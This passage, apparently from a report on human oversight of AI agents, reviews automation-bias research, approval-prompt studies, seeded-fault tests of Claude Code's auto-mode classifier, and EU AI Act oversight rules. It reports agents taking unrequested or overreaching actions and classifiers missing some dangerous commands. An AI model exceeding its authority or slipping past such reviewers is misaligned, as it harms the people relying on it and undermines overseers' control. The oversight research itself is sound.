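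After about 20 minutes, the volunteers whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures. They detected about a third of them on average, compared with about 82% for those whose automation varied in reliability. Other volunteers, who only had to monitor the automation, detected failures very efficiently regardless of whether its reliability was constant. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other work to do, as the employee in the finance department also does.

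Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias more directly in an experiment published in 1999 and detailed in Skitka's final report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. Over eight trials, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that signaled events and gave instructions for responding. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

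| Events | Number | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid gave a correct instruction | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| The aid gave no instruction | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| The aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 (by subtraction) | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid handled five more events in a hundred correctly than students without it. But they caught only 59% of the events the aid missed, while students without it caught 97% of those events. They also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. If the 88 events the aid got right were routine invoices and the 12 it got wrong were attempted frauds, a company could easily be worse off with the aid.

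The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, though it was actually right 94% of the time. They relied on it more than their own estimates could justify. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Professional experience did not remove the problem. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. When pilots later described their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" expected signs of a problem that had not been there. An employee may likewise sincerely say they compared the two account numbers when they did not, so a record of which screens they opened would be better evidence.

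Having a partner made no significant difference to error rates when Skitka's team compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and the other helped to monitor while doing arithmetic. Across all conditions, participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six opportunities for each. A parallel study at NASA also found automation bias in two-pilot crews, but it did not test pilots working alone.

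Skitka's pairs shared one display and one set of buttons, so their results may not apply to two independent checks, such as those the AI Act requires for biometric matches. However, the results suggest that a company gains little by seating a second employee beside the first.

### How attention links the two

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap. They argue that automation bias partly depends on processes of attention similar to those behind complacency. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

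When a system is usually right, people gradually shift their attention to other work and check the original information less often. They may then miss a problem that the system did not flag, or follow a wrong recommendation without seeing the evidence against it. They may also see the evidence but give it too little weight. For example, an employee might open the signed contract, see the old account number, and still accept the agent's explanation that the contract is out of date.

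These failures need different remedies. If the employee never opens the contract, the interface can show the contract's account number beside the new one. If the employee reads it but believes the agent, the company needs a rule that someone phones the supplier regardless of the agent's explanation.

### Advice from language models

The aids in the early experiments gave short instructions. A language model can also generate arguments for its answer and replies to doubts, which may make users more likely to accept its mistakes.

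Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 reasoning questions, discuss five of them with an adviser and then revise their answers. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much people still relied on it.

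When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without this feedback, a consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and a helpful one 38%. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

An overseer often gets no prompt feedback on their decisions. A company may discover a fraudulent payment only weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money, and it may never learn that it rejected a good applicant. It could provide some feedback by having a colleague independently check a sample of the overseer's decisions and report the results the same day.

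The questions in this research were so hard that students in a preliminary test, choosing between two answers, got only 47% right. Participants therefore had little knowledge to help them resist a confident argument, while an employee who has dealt with the packaging supplier for years has more. Even so, Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion, which is a reason to show overseers the original records before the agent's account of them.

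Experts doing familiar work seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Five of the other nine used paid online workers, who had an incentive to finish quickly and no stake in the tasks.

Experts still make some automation bias errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could change their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI's estimate across a 25% threshold. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases but replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. The researchers report those 38 cases as a bias rate of about 7%. That rate counts all assessments, including those where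 the AI was right, so it understates how often experts gave way when the AI wrongly contradicted them. Under time pressure, the rate did not change, but the resulting errors were larger.

### Telling good outputs from bad

The share of an agent's errors that an employee catches is an incomplete measure of oversight, because an employee who rejected everything would get a perfect score. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory, which separates the sensitivity and response bias that this score combines. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily they report an error when they see some evidence of one.

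Both can be calculated from two figures: the share of wrong outputs to which the person objects (*H*) and the share of right outputs to which they object (*F*). The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle:

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

response bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means that the person is better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, and a lower *c* means that they object on weaker evidence. Suppose an employee reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and the company tries two ways of helping.

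| Condition | *d′* | *c* | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.54 | 0.51 | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 |
| A warning makes the employee more sceptical | 1.54 | 0.07 | 76 of 100 | 180 of 900 |
| The screen shows better evidence | 2.50 | 0.51 | 77 of 100 | 35 of 900 |

The warning and the better evidence are almost equally effective at catching errors, but the warning doubles the number of needless objections, while the better evidence cuts it by more than half.

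The warning may still be worthwhile. It catches 16 more errors but leads to 90 more needless objections, so it is worth using if a missed error does more harm than about six of those objections. That is easily true when an objection means a phone call to a supplier. It is less clear in recruitment, where an overseer who wrongly moves one applicant up the list moves another down. The direction of the risk also depends on the task. For the analysts described in Benk (2026), who confirm suspects with the help of AI, acting on weaker evidence means more false accusations, even if overall accuracy stays high.

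A general warning probably changes response bias more than sensitivity, because it appears on good and bad outputs alike and so doesn't help people tell them apart. It can improve sensitivity only indirectly, if it persuades someone to check the output, for example by opening the contract or phoning the supplier.

The experiment with single students and pairs tested such a warning. Some participants received the usual training, which mentioned that they could check the aid's instructions. Others learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. This briefing reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors, which may be because a silent aid gives people no specific instruction to doubt. The researchers did not measure how often people rejected correct instructions, so the improvement may have come from telling correct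 and incorrect instructions apart better, from greater scepticism towards all instructions, or from both.

### Countermeasures

Telling people to check has a poor record. In the same experiment, a third group was taught that they must verify every instruction, and half of all participants saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. The prompt appeared whether or not anything was wrong, like a standing notice under an agent's output that it may contain mistakes.

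The results on accountability are mixed. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. If so, requiring a signature on an approval form would not make others as careful.

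Training with planted failures has somewhat better support. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. They measured complacency by how much of the relevant information people checked before accepting a diagnosis. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid in training checked significantly more, though still not always enough. This supports the forced-error mode in the Spanish guide. Trainers should mix the planted errors with plenty of correct outputs, since trainees who see mostly errors may learn only to object.

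In its review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI. But they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If an agent asks an employee to approve a supplier's new bank account, the explanation "The new account is genuine because the supplier's email confirms it" sounds reasonable but gives the employee nothing independent to check. A link to the signed contract, with the account number highlighted, takes ten seconds to check and does not depend on the agent's reasoning.

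Another approach is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in 2021 that this and similar measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that chose its interface by employee preference might remove the features that reduce over-reliance. Deciding first does not always work, however. Experts in the pathology experiment sometimes abandoned correct estimates they had already recorded.

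Nobody could decide independently on each of an agent's four hundred tool calls, but an employee could do so for the few that matter most. When a supplier's bank details change, the payment screen could hide the new account number and ask the employee to type the one from the signed contract. Ordinary software would then compare the two, so a forged number would be caught even if the employee suspected nothing. Similarly, a recruiter could rank ten randomly chosen applicants before seeing the agent's ranking.

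The benefit of showing people both sides of a question is less well established. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), some participants saw a language model's arguments for each of two possible answers before discussing the question with the model. In an exploratory analysis, they were more accurate than other participants when the model's own guess was wrong, but the planned test of this effect was not significant. The experiment also found no evidence that people using the model were more accurate than the model alone. A person who doesn't improve accuracy may still be useful for halting payments or taking responsibility, but a company should not count them as an extra check on the answers.

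The simplest measure may be to make corrections easy. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed labels that an AI system had suggested, and they were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. On many approval screens, accepting takes one click but changing something opens a form. Holding a payment should take a single action, as the stop control does.

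### A legal duty to stay aware

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that Article 14 is, to their knowledge, the first provision of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. They think the article's duty to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias is poorly matched to the problem.

The EU AI Act places the duty concerning automation bias on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But the bias also depends on workload, tiredness, training and accountability, most of which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should have a corresponding duty under Article 26, at least for the causes they control, although that article does not mention automation bias.

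Laux and Ruschemeier think notifying overseers of automation bias is not enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and the measures must therefore make the bias less likely. Some measures that do this, such as reducing an overseer's workload, do not make anyone more aware of the bias, so they think the Article's wording on awareness unnecessarily narrows the range of remedies.

Enforcing awareness of automation bias would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind. An authority could look for biased decisions instead, but a single decision rarely proves bias. Even an overseer who catches 90% of errors will sometimes approve a forgery. Repeating the work as an experiment afterwards would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials and the times of decisions. If the log shows that a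 recruiter approved 280 rejections in four minutes, an expert could judge the review inadequate without knowing what the recruiter believed about automation.

An authority must also know which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer and colleagues in which the provider of a recruitment system regards a selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold and signals unfairness. Inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, so a recruiter may reasonably think the numbers are too small to show anything. EU discrimination law also does not treat the provider's threshold as decisive. If the recruiter accepts the selection, people can disagree about whether this was automation bias or sound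 judgement.

The Act could also lead providers to do what Laux and Ruschemeier call overcorrecting. It names the tendency to accept outputs too readily but not the tendency to reject them too readily, so a provider might comply by making overseers distrust everything. In the example of 1,000 outputs, the warning overcorrects when it doubles the number of needless objections. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may tolerate such mistakes because they at least leave the decision with a person, but they would still harm the deployer and the people affected.

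An AI system on the EU AI Act's Annex III list can be exempted as low-risk if it only checks a completed human assessment and is not meant to replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. The provider judges whether its system qualifies. An overseer with automation bias may still follow an exempt system, but the duty to keep overseers aware of the bias does not apply because the system is not classed as high-risk.

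Data protection law deals more closely with how automated results influence human decisions. In *SCHUFA*, a case on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision can count as automated if it is decisively based on an automated result, even when a person formally makes it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's awareness duty and still be making automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to the process does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

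Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that companies have to keep up with it. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for bias could be the "gold standard" but doubt that legislators or standards bodies would demand this for every high-risk system. A checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper.

Much of their criticism has a good answer. Article 14 requires effective oversight as well as awareness, and a provider can pursue effectiveness through design and testing without proving anything about an overseer's state of mind. For example, if the payment screen makes the employee enter the account number from the contract, the company can plant forged numbers in practice runs and count how many get through. It can also include genuine changes of account and count the needless objections. The wording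 on awareness doesn't prevent a provider from using such seeded-fault tests, though whether regulators should require them is a separate question.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that testing takes expertise in psychology, that results from one workplace may not hold in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests. The paper suggests combining checklists with testing, for example by using a checklist first and running an experiment when the answers are unclear. A checklist could establish that the recruitment agent's overseer has received training and has a stop button, but not whether the overseer notices a bad ranking.

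Testing also works best where everyone agrees on what an error is. A company can plant a forged account number and score the result easily, because nobody would dispute that the number is wrong. To plant an unfair ranking, it first has to choose a definition of fairness, and the test then measures how well recruiters apply that definition.

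## Do people catch harmful actions when agents ask for approval?

Approval prompts make it easy to test an overseer because the answer is either yes or no. They are also the most common safeguard on agents that act for someone, as Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) note in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. When the invoice agent asks to pay the packaging supplier €18,400, the prompt prevents the fraud only if the employee reads it, can tell from it that something is wrong, and refuses.

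In experiments published in 2026, people refused from 14% to 76% of the requests they should have refused. Much of this variation is probably due to differences in how rare the bad requests were and what the approval prompts showed.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

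More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops). Anthropic thinks that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

That may be right, but interruptions are weak evidence that people catch harmful actions. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little real-time monitoring. They set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and reviewed its work afterwards.

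Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Most of these stops had little to do with danger. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of them and asked for approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%. Anthropic adds that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

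The study covers one company's products, and a Claude model did much of the classifying. Nearly half of the tool calls in the wider data came from software engineering, where a user can often check the result by running it, which an employee can't do with a bank transfer.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

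A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that an employee is approving requests out of habit. If 10 of an invoice agent's 10,000 weekly actions are harmful and every action needs the employee's approval, a perfect employee would approve 99.9% of them. One who approved only 97% would refuse 300 actions, at least 290 of them harmless. To tell whether the employee is paying attention, a company has to know how many requests the employee should have refused.

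A comparison within the same product is more informative. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they evidently read them and had opinions about them. But a developer can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many harmful plans people catch.

Developers' accounts suggest that they pay little attention to many permission requests. Of the 107 software practitioners questioned in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

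About three quarters of respondents said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is a sensible way to limit effort, but it fails when a harmful request looks routine.

Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still approve some types of agent action without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as reading secret files and running destructive commands. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote.

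Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

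They also point out that approving a familiar or low-risk action without checking it closely can be reasonable. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither can measure how many harmful actions got through.

### One dangerous command per session

To count those, Anthropic ran a seeded-fault test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

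The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Auto mode also blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed. The 5% figure is rough because it rests on six cases, but it gives little reason to expect a person clicking through prompts to catch what auto mode misses.

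The testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but if the people who clicked fastest were more likely to reach 50 prompts, that could also account for some of the drop.

The setting could have biased the result in either direction. Testers with no project of their own to lose may have cared less than a developer would, but people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which made them easier to spot than a forged account number in an ordinary payment request would be.

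Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that did better in it. It published the results in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default, where it also claimed that teams using auto mode proposed about 25% more code changes.

The same article compares harm in real use. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is better evidence than an approval rate, but it doesn't measure harm avoided, because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and the comparison leaves out sessions that the safety system didn't flag.

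### Smaller experiments by other researchers

People did much better in two independent experiments, in which bad requests were far more common.

| Experiment | People | Bad requests among the prompts | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | One per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt showing consequences | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 76% |
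| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Yan, prompts chosen by a model | 44 people | 7 of 10 | 54% |

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language.

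Not all of these actions were harmful. When the assistant had to get approval for every action, 88% of participants let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while 35% let it read their bank transactions. So people sometimes approved an action because they were happy with the extra help.

In another group, a model let 8 routine actions through and sent the other 10 to participants for approval, including all 7 unrequested actions. Participants still approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time, even though having fewer prompts should have left them more attention for each.

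A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved two thirds of the actions they hadn't requested. The groups didn't differ reliably in how much control they felt they had, so a company can't use employees' sense of control to test whether its prompts work.

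Supervision can help in other settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people oversee agents on websites designed to manipulate users. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, oversight improved avoidance of the manipulation but narrowed people's attention and increased their mental load.

### What the prompt leaves out

A careful reader can still approve a harmful action if the prompt omits what makes it harmful. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies full invoice records into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file's name looks ordinary. Only the earlier copying step shows that the file contains the full records.

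The packaging supplier's payment has the same structure, since the agent changed the account number in an earlier step.

The experiment compared four prompts, each with 20 people. The table's sensitivity figures come from applying the *d′* formula used for automation bias to the pooled results.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Median time |
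|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 1.26 | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 1.45 | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 1.60 | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 1.77 | 33 s |

People got better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, but they also became more willing to refuse requests in general. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the estimated improvement was about 8 percentage points, with an interval from a 4-point decline to a 20-point improvement. Neither arrangement did well when the danger depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

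Better prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, the 400 prompts for a hundred invoices would take 3.7 hours, compared with 1.8 hours for the short descriptions. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe and each person saw only twelve, so it is unclear whether the better prompts would keep their advantage after a week of harmless requests.

Incidents outside the laboratory involve both skipped and unclear approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, which overlap slightly with the 80, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. Such reports can't show how often prompts prevented damage, because people rarely report near misses.

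Seeing an agent make a mistake can lead people to check its work more carefully, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked through programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. They missed 43 of 71 defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They caught 12 of the 24 defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the participants were checking finished code rather than answering approval prompts. Still, if a company planted one forged invoice a year to keep its employees alert, the effect probably wouldn't last until the next one.

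### Letting a machine review the actions

One conclusion from these results is that software should review each action and people should handle the exceptions. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

The strongest argument for using a classifier is that it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's test, its block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Hossain and colleagues built an automated monitor that detected 89% of the 120 violations in their benchmark. When they let it block actions, the share of runs in which one agent did something unsafe fell from 43% to 5%.

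Results on real mistakes are worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions during the company's own work. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The article says auto mode can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Nobody has tested whether the invoice agent's reviewer would perform equally well. If it did, then in a week of 10,000 actions it would stop about 8 of the 10 harmful ones, let 2 through and block 40 harmless ones. The employee could check 48 blocked actions in a week far more easily than 10,000 prompts. But the two harmful payments that got through could cost the company more than the employee's pay for the week.

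Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant prompts don't make people safe. But he objects that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Yan cites a separate stress test in which automated permission systems also missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority.

So the reviewer needs oversight too. Asking a person to confirm each of its decisions would bring back the 10,000 prompts. Random checks wouldn't help much, because if 2 of roughly 9,950 allowed actions are harmful, a sample of 100 has about a 2% chance of including one. The company would learn more by planting harmful actions in test runs, counting how many the reviewer stops, and repeating this whenever the model or its rules change. Outside testers can also help, as when Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. After changes based on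 its findings, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

A person can do this work slowly, with the evidence in front of them, which is a better use of human judgement than answering dozens of approval prompts in an afternoon. Common-cause failure remains a problem, because Anthropic's classifier and the agent it reviews both run on Claude models and could share the same flaws. The company would also need someone with the authority to switch the reviewer off or tighten its rules.

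People may not handle the exceptions well. In Yan's study, participants approved almost half of the unrequested actions that a model had flagged for them. They may have treated the prompt as a formality because it described the action but didn't explain why the model had stopped it. An employee who receives a payment exception should see which limit the payment crossed and the evidence.

### Asking about plans and irreversible steps

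The other conclusion is that people should still make decisions, but less often, and at points where they can judge the action and their decision still matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that oversight of each action is already under strain, and describes a move towards reviewing plans, flagging irreversible actions and redirecting agents during a task. OpenAI's Operator, for example, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

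Developers seem to want something similar. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when its instructions were ambiguous.

The best direct comparison is *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested four strategies with 48 people. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies weren't correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they became visible. Approving a plan seems to prevent some problematic actions without making people much better at stopping the rest.

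In the invoice example, the employee approves the plan before the agent has opened the email with the forged note, so the employee can't spot the fraud by reading the plan. But the plan can set conditions that the payment tool can enforce, such as paying only to account numbers already on file. A changed number then counts as a departure from the plan and triggers a prompt.

Asking for approval only before irreversible steps would remove most prompts in many jobs, since only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's usage study appeared irreversible. Paying invoices would still require 100 prompts, because a quarter of the agent's 400 calls are bank transfers. The company would have to group these transfers. One screen could list the 96 invoices that match their orders and go to known accounts, with the total, and the four with changed accounts could each get a separate prompt. The employee would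 then make five decisions instead of 400, which would take 15 minutes at three minutes each.

Grouping lets one careless click approve 96 payments, so ordinary software should decide which invoices belong in the group by comparing each account number with the one on file. If the agent sorted them, any forged invoice it missed would end up among the routine ones.

A company can combine both approaches by having a machine review all 400 calls and the employee make the five decisions. This looks better than either approach alone. The evidence for automated review is a large gap in coding work, measured by the company that sells it. The evidence for plans and grouped prompts comes from smaller studies and the fact that people do reject plans. However, Yan's results suggest that cutting the number of prompts doesn't by itself make anyone stricter.

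*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends judging oversight by detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and recovery, not by whether an approval prompt exists. A company that tests an employee with forged account numbers should therefore also record how long each decision took and whether the money would still have been in the company's account when the employee objected.

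## Which specifications could be written into law

Any company can run seeded-fault tests on its own staff. Before lawmakers require such tests, or stop controls and alarms like those of pilots and reactor operators, they need grounds for thinking that cockpit and control-room rules suit AI agents. The argument has four premises:

1. The law requires human oversight to be effective.
2. Oversight is effective only if a person can notice a problem, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs.
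3. Aviation and nuclear specifications turn those abilities into something engineers can test.
4. The specifications also work for AI agents.

If all these premises are true, lawmakers have good reason to adopt the specifications, either in law or through supporting standards. The main problem is the comparison between agents and aircraft, but the other premises also need some correction.

### What effective oversight takes

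The AI Act requires effective oversight only of high-risk systems, and not before December 2027, so it doesn't cover the invoice agent. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa as countries that already require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions, but in less specific terms than the Act.

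Article 14 does not define "effective". The EDPS interprets it as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. A recruiter who studies every ranking but never improves one would not meet this standard, and the only way to find out whether a recruiter meets it is to compare results with and without the recruiter.

Acting in time matters most when nobody can undo the harm. An overseer who reviews last week's rejections is too late to help those applicants but can still correct the ranking for the next ones. A company can also give the overseer more time, for example by holding a payment until someone has phoned the supplier. A law should regulate how much time the whole arrangement gives the overseer, because reacting faster is only one way to act in time.

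Overseers also need permission to act. EDPS (2025) lists several wrong assumptions about human oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and that they have appropriate mechanisms to override the system. Even with better buttons, the finance employee whose manager complains about every late payment may notice the forged account number, know which button holds the payment, and still let the payment through.

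Some requirements in the aviation and nuclear documents are easier to test than others. An inspector can check in a minute whether the autopilot button is on the control wheel, but needs an experiment to find out whether an alert leads crews to the right action. Some of the precise figures rest on little evidence, such as the three seconds that the FAA allows for a pilot's reaction in cruise. Boeing did test its assumptions about MCAS, but in a simulator that left out the other alerts. Lawmakers can learn from the two industries what to measure and how to challenge a manufacturer's figures, but the figures themselves have to be worked out for each task.

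### Where agents differ from aircraft and reactors

An airline pilot needs a rating for the type of aircraft, and the NRC licenses US reactor operators for a particular plant, where they take an operating test every year. An employee might start overseeing an AI agent after watching a half-hour video. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to have the necessary competence and training, but not a licence.

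This rules out copying response times from trained crews. It also makes the interface more important, because an untrained person is less able to make up for a bad one. Boeing could at least expect pilots to have memorised a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but the invoice agent's screen would have to show the employee what to do.

Failures are a harder problem. Aircraft manufacturers list the ways each system can fail and show that catastrophic failures are extremely improbable, which means they are expected less than about once per billion flight hours. Nobody can list all the ways an agent that chooses its own sequence of actions can fail, let alone estimate how likely each failure is.

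The nuclear industry faced a smaller version of this problem after Three Mile Island, where operators misdiagnosed the accident. US plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that crews could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first identifying the cause. A developer can similarly list the effects an agent can have. The invoice agent can cause harm only by paying, sending email or changing records. For each, the developer can ask what the worst result would be and test whether the employee can prevent it. The test applies whether the cause is a forged note, a faulty update or a misplaced decimal point.

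The specifications are most credible for agents with few, well-defined tools. An agent with a browser and a command line can do almost anything a person can do at a computer, so a list of its effects would be as open-ended as a list of causes. A regulator could reasonably ask the maker of an agent with broader tools to narrow them before claiming that a person oversees the agent.

An airliner has two pilots, while one employee may have twenty agents. Any limit on alarms therefore has to apply to the total number reaching each person. If a law instead limited each agent to one alarm every ten minutes, twenty compliant agents could send that employee twenty alarms in that time, twice the threshold for an alarm flood.

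Finally, a certified aircraft changes slowly, and its manufacturer has to show that any significant change is safe. But a developer can replace the model inside an agent overnight, and test results from last month may then no longer apply.

### The European aviation regulator's own AI proposal

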